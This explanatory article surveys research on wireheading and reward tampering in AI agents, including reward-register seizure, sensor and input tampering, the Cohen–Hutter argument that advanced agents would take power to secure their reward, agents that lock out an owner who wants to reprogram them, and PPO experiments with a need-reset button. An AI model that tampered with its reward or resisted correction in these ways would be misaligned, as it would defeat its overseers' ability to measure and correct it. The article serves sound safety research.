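# Wireheading and Stagnation in AI Reward Design, and the Case for Rewarding Growth

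## Rewards, wireheading, stagnation and growth: the basic ideas

Wireheading and stagnation are two ways an artificial intelligence (AI) that learns from reward can fail. A system wireheads when it raises its reward by interfering with how that reward is measured or delivered, instead of doing the task. It stagnates when its objective only penalises harm, so that doing nothing earns the best score. Stagnation can also mean that a society stops developing under the influence of its machines. Some authors propose to solve both problems by rewarding growth, either in the machine's own learning or in the lives and options of the people around it. Most of the terms used to judge that proposal come from reinforcement learning.

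### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Researchers call the program the agent and everything outside it the environment. At each step the agent observes some of the environment's state and takes an action. The environment changes, and the agent receives a number, the reward signal. The reward function is the rule that turns states or observations into that number. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions, and is now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

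Training aims at the return, the sum of rewards over a whole episode or lifetime, so an agent can learn to pass up a small reward now for a larger one later. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps after the first counts for about 0.37. A lower γ makes the agent more short-sighted.

In DoorKey, a small puzzle that researchers often use for experiments, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal square. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) describes a version in which the agent receives a reward of 1 − 0.9t/T if it reaches the goal at step t of a possible T, and nothing otherwise. With a limit of 640 steps, the reward is 0.91 for arriving at step 64 and 0.1 for arriving at the last step. The agent gets no separate reward for picking up the key or unlocking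 the door. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook of the field, recommends this approach of specifying what the designer wants to achieve and leaving open how. That freedom also lets an agent find routes to reward that the designer never had in mind.

The designer wants an outcome, but the agent gets a number computed from some measurement of it. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) distinguish the intended reward, which depends on the true state of the world, from the implemented reward, which depends only on observations. The agent optimises the implemented reward. Their example is an agent that learns to write summaries and gets its reward from a quality score. It can raise the score by writing better summaries or by gaining control of the process that produces the score.

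Sutton and Barto rule out the second route by assumption. They count the computation of reward as part of the environment because the agent, they assume, cannot change it arbitrarily. A programmer can make that true in a simulated puzzle. But if a program has access to the computer that calculates its reward, or to the people who supply it, the assumption depends on how the system is engineered and may not hold.

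### The rats and the wire

The idea of wireheading goes back to a laboratory accident in 1953, when the psychologist James Olds and Peter Milner, then a graduate student, were working together at McGill University. An electrode meant for one region of a rat's brain landed in another. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, reprints Olds's account of what followed. The experimenters gave the rat a mild shock to the brain whenever it walked to a certain corner of its box, and the rat kept going back there. Later they withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat on a T-shaped platform with mash in both arms. They stimulated its brain when it was halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point, and it stopped there every time without going on to the food.

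Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that electrically stimulating certain parts of a rat's brain acts as a reward. Olds (1958) reviewed the later experiments in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*. He let rats stimulate their own brains by stepping on a pedal. Rats that were used to the box stepped on the pedal at most five times an hour when it delivered no current, but as many as 7,000 times an hour when it delivered current through an electrode in the most effective place. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. To get more stimulation, well-fed rats crossed a grid that gave their feet far more painful shocks than rats would endure for food after a day without it.

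Olds reports that rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing for as long as their bodies allowed, while others, with electrodes in the telencephalon, slowed down considerably over a day of free access and seemed sated. In the popular version, for instance in AISafety.info's *What is wireheading*, some of the rats pressed until they died of hunger or thirst. Later experimenters did see rats starve when food and stimulation were available together for only a limited time each day.

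The word "wireheading" comes from fiction. In Larry Niven's novella *Death by Ecstasy* (1969) and related stories, a wirehead is a person with an implant that stimulates the brain's pleasure centre, and wireheads usually die because they neglect everything else. Writers on AI later applied the word to machines. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) compares a rat that pushes a bar to send current to its reward centre with a learning agent from a 2011 thought experiment by Ring and Orseau. The agent acts on a device, the "delusion box", that raises the reward the agent observes.

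The comparison concerns the mechanism, so a machine that feels no pleasure can still wirehead. It only has to raise its reward signal by interfering with the measurement or delivery of reward instead of achieving what the signal was meant to measure. Many researchers call this reward tampering. Why a reward-maximising agent would have a formal incentive to do it is a separate question.

### Where wireheading stops

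Reward hacking means earning high reward without achieving the intended result. Africa and Ting treat wireheading as a subset of it, but many other exploits don't tamper with the measurement. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an agent raised its score by circling and hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race. Metoyer calls this farming, in which an agent repeats a rewarded event in the world, such as dropping a key and picking it up, only to collect the reward again. The agent really does pick up the key each time, so the count is correct, and the fault is in the designer's choice of what to reward.

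Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Defining AI wireheading*, looked for the border between wireheading and other behavior by imagining an AI that controls the weather and is rewarded for raising air pressure. The AI might rewrite the internal counter that holds its reward, alter the wire that feeds the counter, threaten the people who decide what goes down the wire, or take over all the world's barometers and set them to a high reading. Armstrong counts all four as wireheading.

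He says the same of an AI that builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in extra air. Each barometer still correctly measures the pressure inside its dome, but that pressure no longer indicates the weather.

Then the AI fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide. Pressure rises everywhere and the barometers show it correctly, but the result is a catastrophe instead of the pleasanter weather people hoped for. Armstrong calls this a failure of alignment, meaning that the AI's goal differs from what people wanted, but he no longer thinks "wireheading" clearly fits, because the AI has changed the world on the same scale as its goal. His definition depends on the difference in scale between the goal and what the agent manipulates. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards the goal, it manipulates a *narrow* channel that is supposed to measure the goal, and the channel then stops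 measuring it.

Armstrong accepts that the word "narrow" makes the boundary of wireheading vague. If the domes grew until they merged into a single dome around the planet, a clear case of wireheading would gradually become a case where the AI has done what it was told. The label also depends on the designer's purpose. If the designer wanted only high readings, an AI that set the barometers to high would be doing its job.

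A reader of the post asked why the distinction matters, since the remedy for every exploit is a reward that matches the real goal. The reply was that different failures may need different remedies, and the weather case supports this. A more careful reward function, one that also accounts for the composition of the air, would give the AI no credit for the carbon dioxide. But it would not help with a counter that the AI can overwrite, because the AI could overwrite the careful function's output just as easily. Africa and Ting make the same distinction. They say that ordinary reward hacking requires better specification, whereas wireheading requires systems in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot gain control of it. The domes are an awkward case because someone has to guard the air around the instruments as well as the instruments themselves.

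### Inaction and societal stagnation

"Stagnation" has two largely unrelated meanings. One is inaction, where the agent itself stagnates. For example, a delivery robot's reward function might subtract a point for every collision and give no credit for delivering parcels. The robot's highest possible return is then zero, which it can guarantee by never leaving the depot. A reward function that penalises harm or change and gives no reward for achievement is a safety-only objective.

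Societal stagnation occurs when the values, knowledge or abilities of the people whom the AI serves stop developing. A very busy AI could cause this, for instance by answering every question so readily that people lose the habit of finding things out for themselves. The robot in the depot, by contrast, does nothing to hold a society back. Neither condition implies the other, so each needs its own evidence.

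A researcher can test for inaction directly by running the agent in a simulation, counting the tasks it completes, and comparing it with an agent that gets credit for parcels. In a small enough environment, she can also calculate which policy has the highest return and check whether an agent following it ever moves. Societal stagnation is much harder to establish. Researchers would have to observe people over years to see whether their opinions grow more alike, whether those who rely on an AI lose skills, and whether new ideas still appear. Most importantly, they would need to know how the same people would have fared without the AI, and they have no equivalent society without it for comparison.

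A machine may also be idle because of wireheading rather than a safety-only objective. AISafety.info points out that an AI which has set its own reward to the maximum might stop doing anything, although a powerful one might instead act to keep people from interfering. The robot in the depot is idle because its reward function works as written and gives the most reward for idleness, whereas the wireheaded machine has bypassed its reward function. Since the two may look the same from outside, someone who wants to repair either of them has to examine the reward.

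### Growth rewards and flourishing objectives

A growth reward is a reward for improvement in some quantity q. The simplest form is the change in q from one step to the next, q(t+1) − q(t), so an agent that reaches a high level and stays there receives no further reward. The definition doesn't specify the quantity, which could be the agent's own knowledge or the options open to a person. Metoyer lists learning progress among the bonuses that researchers already use to make agents explore. Researchers measure a person's options with empowerment, which is how much an agent's or a person's actions can affect what happens next.

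Homeostatic rewards also reward change, but only back toward a fixed point. The agent is rewarded for bringing its internal needs down to a set level, much as eating removes hunger. In Metoyer's version, each need is a number between 0 and 1, the agent's "drive" is the sum of the squared needs, and the reward at each step is the fall in drive. An agent that starts with three needs at 0.5 has a drive of 0.75 (three times 0.25), so its total homeostatic reward for the episode cannot exceed 0.75. The needs also rise by a fixed amount at every step, which Metoyer calls growth. "Need growth rate" is a safer name, since it only sets how fast the needs return and does not reward improvement.

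A flourishing objective aims at people living well in several respects, including their own development. Philosophers disagree about what living well consists of, but a thought experiment retold by AISafety.info illustrates why one might look beyond pleasure. A powerful AI with the goal of making humans happy pumps them full of heroin, and so wireheads the people instead of itself. Under an objective that also counts what people learn, do and become, the drugged population would not be a success, at least on paper. Satisfying people's requests is too narrow a target for a similar reason, because a person can get everything she asks for and still stop developing.

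A growth reward is a reward for an increase in some quantity, whatever the quantity is. A flourishing objective concerns how well people's lives are going, whether the designer rewards their present state or their improvement. A robot rewarded for learning to juggle has a growth reward but no flourishing objective. An AI rewarded for how well its users are living at the moment, including their learning, has a flourishing objective but no growth reward. A reward for improvement in those users' lives would be both. In all of these cases, some instrument, survey or model has to turn the quantity into a number before it can reach the agent.

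### The argument for rewarding growth

Put as an argument, the case for growth rewards has four premises:

1. Agents that seek reward tend to wirehead.
2. Safety-only objectives tend to produce stagnation.
3. A growth reward avoids both failures.
4. A growth reward brings no failure that is worse.

If all four are true, designers have good reason to reward growth, but any of them could be false even if the others are true. Researchers already dispute the first. According to AISafety.info, some think AI wireheading is unlikely, including proponents of shard theory, the view that training gives an agent many drives tied to particular situations instead of a single drive to pursue reward.

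The second and third premises have to use "stagnation" in the same sense. For example, experiments showing that agents stop acting under a safety-only objective don't support using a growth reward to keep a society's values from becoming fixed, because those are different problems. The fourth premise needs the widest search for evidence, because a new reward may go wrong in ways that neither "wireheading" nor "stagnation" describes.

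## Why an agent might take over its own reward, and designs that remove the motive

Suppose a cleaning robot receives a reward of 1 for each room it cleans. It can clean one room per step and has 100 steps, so it can earn a total reward of 100 by cleaning. The reward passes through a register, a memory cell on a computer at the far end of the building. Instead of cleaning, the robot could spend its first 10 steps getting to that computer and setting the register to give a reward of 10 at every step, whether or not the rooms are clean. It would then receive 900 over the remaining 90 steps.

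A robot that picks the plan with the highest return will seize the register and clean no rooms. With n steps left, cleaning brings n and seizing the register brings 10(n − 10), so seizing it gives a higher return whenever at least 12 steps remain. Discounting doesn't change the ranking unless it is severe. With γ = 0.99, cleaning is worth about 63 and seizure about 538. Cleaning is worth more only if γ is below about 0.79, because the robot then gives so little weight to later rewards that they don't make up for ten steps without reward.

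The example assumes that the robot can reach the register, can foresee what would happen there, and chooses plans by their predicted return. Researchers disagree most about whether trained systems choose plans this way.

### The incentive in formal terms

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) describe a chess program that gets a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately capable program does best by learning to win. A sufficiently capable one could alter its sensors so that they always report a win.

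Their model separates two numbers. A judge looks at the state of the world, s, and issues an inner reward, which is the true value of that state. The agent receives only the observed reward, r, which is the inner reward after it has passed through the agent's sensors:

r = d(inner reward)

Here d stands for whatever the agent has done to those sensors. In an untouched system, d leaves the number as it was. If the chess program has fixed its sensor at 1, d turns every inner reward into 1. A standard reinforcement learner gives each action a the value

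V(a) = Σ P(s | a) P(r | s) r

This is the observed reward the agent expects, summed over the states and rewards that might follow. The sum does not include the inner reward. If the agent predicts a reward of 1 with certainty from tampering and an expected reward below 1 from honest play, tampering has the higher value.

An agent could instead maximise a utility function u, which assigns a value directly to states of the world. It would choose the action a that maximises Σ P(s | a) u(s), so it would gain nothing by altering a sensor. Hibbard proposed agents of this type as a way to avoid wireheading. But someone has to write u, and nobody knows how to do that for a vague goal such as making people happy. The function also has to work on the agent's internal representation of the world, which its designers may be unable to read if the agent is a neural network.

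*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides tampering by what the agent interferes with. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the rule that computes the reward, or its output, as the cleaning robot does at the register. In input tampering, the agent leaves the rule alone and feeds it false information. The paper's example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its satellite navigation receiver, exploits the bug so that it appears to have reached its destination, and stops driving. Armstrong's domes around the barometers would also count as input tampering.

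A small grid world illustrates both. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area and receives

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the area)

The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so the correct reward values are θ_diamond = 1 and θ_rock = −1, but the program starts with a rule that rewards rocks instead. If the agent crosses the square where the user stands, the user corrects both values. Stepping on either of two other squares flips one of the values. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both values to 1 and then collects rocks as well as diamonds. In a second version, the agent can't change the values, but it can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering its whole field of view with them and then visiting the goal area.

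Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward, so there must be a chain of arrows from one of its actions, through the event, to a reward. A chain shows only that the incentive is possible, so they claim only that a standard agent *may* have a reason to tamper. For instance, an agent has nothing to gain by tampering if its reward function already gives the maximum in every state. If an agent steers by the same camera that feeds its reward function, covering the lens also blocks the view it needs for steering, so the motive is stronger when the reward function has its own camera.

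### When the agent has to guess what its reward depends on

These results describe agents that already know tampering would increase their reward. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent would probably discover this on its own, because no observation can show an agent that its reward represents anything beyond the reward itself.

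"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" describes a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the display and passes the number to the agent as its reward. The agent's past rewards then fit two explanations, that the reward is the number on the box or that it is the number the camera sees, because the two numbers have always matched. The agent can test these explanations by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It receives the number on the paper, which refutes the explanation the designers had hoped for. From then on, the agent's best plan for getting reward is to control what the camera sees.

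Michael Cohen went through the argument's assumptions in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He and Hutter also published a short summary, The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, which adds the last one below:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
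2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes running tests when the information is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't begin with a strong bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
4. A test is cheap.
5. It is possible to gain enough power to secure the reward against interference.
6. Sufficiently advanced agents would beat humans in a direct contest.

The first four lead to tampering, and the other two make it dangerous. An agent that controls its camera can always make that control slightly more secure, against asteroids as well as people, and every improvement takes energy. Cohen and Hutter conclude that such an agent would leave no energy for humans to live on. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) had already described reinforcement learning as giving an agent an incentive to gain arbitrary power in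 order to intervene in its own reward.

The cleaning robot needs only a slight suspicion to justify testing the register. Suppose it assigns probability q to the register setting its reward, and otherwise believes that only clean rooms count. Walking to the register and trying it earns 900 if the register does set the reward. If not, the robot loses 20 steps on the round trip and cleans 80 rooms instead of 100. The trip is worthwhile when 900q + 80(1 − q) is greater than 100, which is true for any q above about 2.4 per cent.

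The argument therefore depends heavily on the third assumption, which Cohen says fails in some settings. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a theory about a planet, a computer and a program that scores the game. The chess program would assign the longer theory such a low probability that it would never test it, and it is hard to see how it could run a test using only chess moves. Cohen expects the assumption to hold for agents whose work already requires a detailed model of cameras, computers and people, because the longer theory adds little complexity to that model.

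One of his interviewers suggested training the bias in by having the designers hold the paper in front of the camera themselves and press a button to mark those rewards as false. Cohen replied that the agent could then adopt a slightly longer explanation, that reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. Repeating this training with many variations might make the unwanted explanation too complicated to be plausible, and he would like someone to investigate that. He has also designed an agent to violate the assumption about planning, so he doesn't regard the conclusion as inevitable.

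Cohen and colleagues discuss several other possible solutions and have concerns about all of them. These solutions include imitating people instead of maximising reward, risk aversion, inferring goals from human behaviour, quantilisation (choosing at random among fairly good plans instead of taking the best), and myopia (planning only a short way ahead). The robot with γ below 0.79 is myopic enough to leave the register alone, but it would also turn down any honest job that needed ten steps of preparation for a reward of the same size.

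### Does reward become the goal?

All of this concerns agents that choose actions for the reward they expect. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce such agents. His argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a neural network directly after it has acted. In the simplest of them, the update is

Δθ = α G ∇ log π(a | s)

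Here θ stands for the network's weights, α for a small step size, G for the return and π(a | s) for the probability of taking action a in state s. The update makes an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. The return is a multiplier in the training program, and the network need not receive it as an input or represent it.

Suppose that each time the cleaning robot sees dirt and vacuums, an update strengthens whatever in its network led it from seeing dirt to vacuuming. No update strengthens going to the register, because the robot has never gone there. It would hardly ever get there by chance, since a robot choosing randomly among five moves would take one particular ten-step route about once in ten million attempts. Some learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest return, but the proofs assume that the agent keeps trying everything, and a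 robot in a real building doesn't.

Turner also argues that training for high reward need not select agents that pursue reward. Evolution selected for the spread of genes, yet few people organise their lives around spreading theirs. If reward and clean rooms always occur together in training, selection favours an agent that pursues clean rooms just as much as one that pursues reward. An agent that pursues clean rooms has a reason to avoid the register, since using it would end the cleaning.

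Brian Tomasik reaches a similar conclusion by another route in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. He argues that simple learners are too unsophisticated to wirehead except by accident, as when a light-seeking robot ends up pressed against a lightbulb. Sophisticated agents with goals about the outside world could work out how to wirehead, but would see that it defeats those goals. In his account, an agent that judges an action by the standards it will have afterward can rewrite them to give itself a perfect score, while one that uses its present standards will rate the rewriting badly. He calls the argument speculative and says he has heard of real AIs that wireheaded. The argument also assumes that the sophisticated agent has goals about the world and judges by its present standards, and someone would have to design or train an agent to do that.

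Critics have replied mainly that the objection covers too few systems. In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted online, a reader of Turner's essay cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest cases are programs written to search through possible futures and choose the one with the most predicted reward. Turner limits his claim to methods without such a search and accepts that an idealised agent defined as a reward maximiser would tamper.

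Cohen would reply by pointing to his first assumption. He grants that an agent can do some narrow jobs well without reasoning about what it should be doing. But an agent that faces one unfamiliar job after another has to work out what earns reward in each. Thinking about the source of reward is then part of being competent, and training will favour it.

Turner has since given up part of his original case, the argument that a network couldn't learn to pursue reward early in training because it would have no concept of reward yet. Language models learn from huge amounts of text before their reinforcement learning begins, and that text includes discussions of reward and of AIs that seek it, so thoughts about reward are there for training to strengthen from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce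 it spontaneously.

Both sides accept that the rewards in training are consistent with more than one goal. Cohen and colleagues expect an advanced agent to test which goal brings reward, whereas Turner expects it to have already settled on one and so have no reason to test. Mathematics can't determine how a given network will generalise, so settling the dispute requires experiments on trained systems. The case for growth rewards starts from the premise that reward-seeking agents tend to wirehead, but that premise doesn't establish how many trained agents seek reward.

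### Judging plans by the current reward function

One defence is to lock the register away. If an attempt to seize it succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt leaves the robot with nothing, seizure is worth 900p. Cleaning is then the better plan if the lock stops more than eight attempts in nine. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to keep up with increasingly capable agents, which may find a way around most defences. They prefer designs in which even a successful seizure is worth nothing to the agent.

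They trace one such design to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was working in 2007 on programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. Before acting, the agent simulates where each plan would lead. It then scores the simulated future with the reward function it has *now*, and ignores whatever reward function it would have by then. If k is the present step, t a later step, S_t the state at that step and R_t the reward function in force there, a standard agent maximises

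Σ R_t(S_t)

and the redesigned agent maximises

Σ R_k(S_t)

The cleaning robot's current rule gives 1 point per room cleaned. When the robot simulates going to the register, no rooms are cleaned in 100 steps, so the plan scores 0. The rewards of 10 that the register would give out don't count, because the current rule gives no credit for them. Cleaning for all 100 steps scores 100. Going to the register and back, then cleaning for the remaining 80 steps, would score only 80.

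A problem arises when people want to change the rule. Suppose the owner plans to come in at step 50 and reprogram the robot to wash windows. The robot could spend 5 steps locking the door to keep the owner out. If it plans for the change, it predicts 50 cleaned rooms with the door open and 95 with the door locked. Washing windows scores nothing under the current rule, so it locks the door. In the grid world, an agent that plans this way avoids the user, keeps its mistaken reward function and gathers rocks.

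Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that plans as if it would always follow its present rule. A robot of this kind predicts that it will clean 100 rooms if it leaves the door open, because it doesn't account for the reprogramming. It would clean 5 fewer rooms if it locked the door, so it leaves the door open. When the owner arrives and changes the rule, it starts washing windows. In the grid world, this variant doesn't detour around the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds, as its designers intended.

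Some existing algorithms may already work like this. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, an online summary of a 2021 paper by Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt, describes standard agents that ignore the possibility that someone will override their actions, and so do nothing to prevent it. Everitt and colleagues suggest Q-learning, a common method that learns a value for each action in each state, as a likely case. Which variant is better depends on whether a designer worries more about accidental damage to the reward function or about an agent that resists correction. An agent that ignores coming changes is also unlikely to prepare for them, for example by preserving things that the next rule might reward.

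Other designs let the agent plan for updates without resisting them. In one, the agent treats the user's goal as an unknown fact and everything the user says as evidence about it. The agent can't change the goal and gains only by learning more about it. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent could still go wrong by forcefully interrogating the user. The designer must also specify in advance how the user's words relate to the goal, and if that specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. In another design, the agent maximises the reward function it predicts the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. It may then ignore a real update that the user would not have made under that policy.

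Having an agent judge outcomes by its current reward function works only under certain conditions. The reward function must affect the world only through what the agent does. If others can read it, the agent might alter it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The reward must also depend on the state of the world, not on which reward function is in force. If the agent plans for changes to its reward function, the function must also carry no information about what will happen next, or the agent might alter it to see how the user reacts.

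The method also doesn't prevent input tampering. Suppose the robot's rule counts the clean floors in its camera image. If the robot tapes a photograph of ten clean floors over the lens, its *current* rule, unchanged, gives the plan a reward of 10 per step. Everitt and colleagues show that, for any task that some fixed policy can reliably complete, a reward function with access to the full history of observations and actions could avoid this problem by rewarding the agent only as long as it follows that policy. But anyone who could write that reward function could program the policy directly.

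Hibbard's more practical idea is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the latest image. A robot that has just taped up a photograph still has a record of the dirty rooms behind it. It needs to keep representing those rooms as dirty to predict what it will see once the photograph comes off. A reward function based on this representation gives no reward for the photograph.

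A belief-based reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, but a network's beliefs don't come with labels. If the function misreads some of them, the agent can earn reward by entering those belief states. The agent's observations must also reveal at some point whether the task is done, or its beliefs won't contain that information. Everitt and colleagues combine belief-based rewards with the agent that ignores future changes to its reward rule, and argue that under reasonable assumptions the result has no incentive for either kind of tampering. They had not yet turned the combination into a practical algorithm.

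### Learning the goal from the reward

With value reinforcement learning, an earlier proposal by Everitt and Hutter, the designer doesn't have to write a utility function by hand. The agent starts with a range of candidate utility functions and a probability for each. It treats each reward as evidence about which candidate is right and tries to maximise utility instead of reward.

This is not enough to stop wireheading, as a small chess example shows. The agent can reach a neutral position or lose. It gives probability 2/3 to a utility function on which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one on which losing is worth +1. Both give the neutral position 0. If the agent lost on purpose with its sensor fixed at 1, it would see a reward of 1 in a lost position, which only the second function allows. It would then be certain that losing is good, so it values this plan at 1 and the neutral position at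 0. The agent tampers with the evidence about its goal rather than directly for reward, but Everitt and Hutter prove that without some further restriction it values every action exactly as a standard reinforcement learner does.

The added restriction allows the agent to take an action only if two predictions agree in every state to which the action might lead. The agent's model of the world gives the probability of each reward it will actually observe in a state, and its candidate utility functions give the probability of each reward if nobody has touched the sensors. Losing with the sensor fixed at 1 fails the test, because the model predicts a reward of 1 with certainty while the candidates give it a probability of only 1/3.

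With the restriction in place, no permitted action can shift the agent's beliefs about its goal in a direction it can foresee. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look shouldn't change how likely you think it is that there is milk inside, although seeing the milk should. An agent that deludes itself is like someone who looks into the fridge while holding up a picture of milk. They prove that the value of a permitted action reduces to

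V(a) = Σ P(s | a) C(u) u(s)

where C(u) is the probability the agent gives to candidate u before it acts. The observed reward has dropped out. In the chess example, losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

At the same stage, the cleaning robot would reject a plan to set the register. Its candidates might give a 1 per cent chance that an uncleaned building is worth 10, but its world model predicts a 10 with certainty once it has set the register. Because the predictions disagree, the robot rules out the plan before comparing any returns. Nobody has to tell it what a register is or which actions count as tampering.

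Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a toy model with 20 states. Each state combined one of five conditions of the world with one of four conditions of the sensor: accurate, inverted, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. Rewards ran from −3 to 3, there were ten candidate utility functions, and an agent could choose which state to enter. A standard reinforcement learner always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The restricted agent first worked out the probabilities of the candidate functions from its reward predictions in two states with accurate sensors. Under most settings, it could then enter only states with accurate sensors. The experiment confirms that the mathematics works as intended in a small, checkable case, but each agent took one action and received one reward, so it provides little evidence about a system that acts and learns for years.

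The theorem has the same limit, and Everitt and Hutter call their results a tentative starting point. The two sets of predictions must agree wherever the sensors are sound, and nobody has a general way to build an agent that meets this condition. Their method requires a few states the designer knows are untampered and a list of candidates that fits the agent's predictions, and they leave open how much error it can tolerate. The restriction also permits some harmless-looking delusions. In the neutral position, where both candidates predict 0, an agent could fix its sensor at 0 and pass the test. It would have no motive to do so, but the proof doesn't rule out accidents or tampering by someone else.

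### The goal itself stays the same

These designs all leave the agent's intended goal unchanged. The robot that scores plans by its current rule and the robot that heads for the register have the same rule, which gives 1 per room cleaned. They differ only in how they apply that rule to the future. So an agent can resist wireheading without a growth reward.

A growth reward alone doesn't provide this resistance either. Suppose the designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for each new cleaning technique it masters, and it masters one per step. If the robot maximises the reward it receives, practising yields 100 and the register still yields 900. If it judges plans by its current rule, practising scores 100 and the register scores 0, as before. A reward for learning might weaken the motive to falsify observations, since an agent learns little from a picture it made itself, but belief-based rewards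 address that motive for ordinary goals too.

Everitt and colleagues say that their designs do not solve the problem of specifying a good reward function. A robot that judges by its current reward rule and earns 1 per room cleaned may still empty its dustbag onto the floor and clean the same room again, because the rule gives it full credit each time.

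## What trained agents do when they can reach their reward

A trained agent that can change its own reward may not behave as theory predicts a perfect reward maximiser would. To find out, researchers give an agent some way of changing its reward, train it with a standard algorithm and check whether it still does the task.

*Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018) was an early attempt to study addictive behavior in trained agents, using the game Snake. The player steers a snake around a grid to eat seeds, which make it longer, and the game ends when the snake hits a wall or its own body. The researchers added a "drug" that gives more immediate points than a seed but also adds more length, which leaves less room to eat later. In one version, a seed was worth 20 points and added one square of length, while a drug was worth 120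 points and added eight. Agents that trained with drugs on the grid scored lower overall than agents for which the drug did nothing. The first group ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant.

Behzadan and colleagues also derived a condition under which a snake is sure to become addicted. On their grid, (k − 1)/γ must exceed 60, where k is the value of a drug relative to a seed. They say their strongest drug meets the condition, but k = 6 and γ = 0.9 give only 5.6. The drug's points count toward the game's official score, so a snake that eats drugs is playing short-sightedly, not interfering with the measurement. An experiment on wireheading in the strict sense has to let the agent change the reward function's inputs.

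### An action that resets the needs

Metoyer did this in DoorKey, the puzzle with a key, a locked door and a goal square. The agents received the usual task reward plus the homeostatic reward for any fall in drive (the sum of the squared needs). The three needs were to see new views, to pick something up and to open or close a door. Each new view lowered the first need by 0.1. Picking up the key reduced the second to zero, and opening or closing the door did the same for the third.

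An agent in DoorKey has seven possible actions, one of which normally does nothing. Metoyer made that idle action set all three needs to zero. An agent that presses this "button" on the first step receives the whole starting drive of 0.75 as reward, without needing the key or door. This is input tampering, because the press changes the need levels that the reward function takes as input.

Repeated pressing adds almost no further reward. If the needs grow by 1/160 per step, then ten steps after a press each need has risen back to about 0.06 and the drive to about 0.012. The agent receives small negative rewards during that rise, and the next press only makes up for them.

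Metoyer trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. PPO judges each action by its advantage, which is how much better things went than the agent expected. Many programmers also normalise the advantages, rescaling them in each batch so that they have the same spread whether the rewards are large or small. Metoyer tried DoorKey with and without normalisation, at two need growth rates, and trained 20 agents per setting for two million steps each. An agent counted as solving the task if it succeeded in at least 90 per cent of episodes over the last tenth of training. A second task, KeyCorridor, requires the agent to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball.

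| Task | Need growth per step | Normalisation | Solved without the button | Solved with the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Across the four DoorKey settings, 71 of 80 agents solved the puzzle without the button and 2 of 80 solved it with the button.

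The failed agents behaved nearly randomly rather than simply pressing the button over and over. In DoorKey, they picked up the key in 73 to 92 per cent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent, and their episodes ran close to the 640-step limit. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and it is 1.95 for an agent that picks among seven actions with equal probability. The typical value for agents with the button was between 1.84 and 1.94, depending on the setting, compared with 0.07 to 1.14 for agents without it.

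An agent choosing at random would press on 14 per cent of steps. The trained agents pressed on 6 to 10 per cent of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19 to 27 per cent when needs grew fast. It is therefore safer to say that PPO fails to learn the task but presses more often when needs grow faster, and Metoyer warns against summing up the result as "PPO learns to tamper".

### The best policy still solves the task

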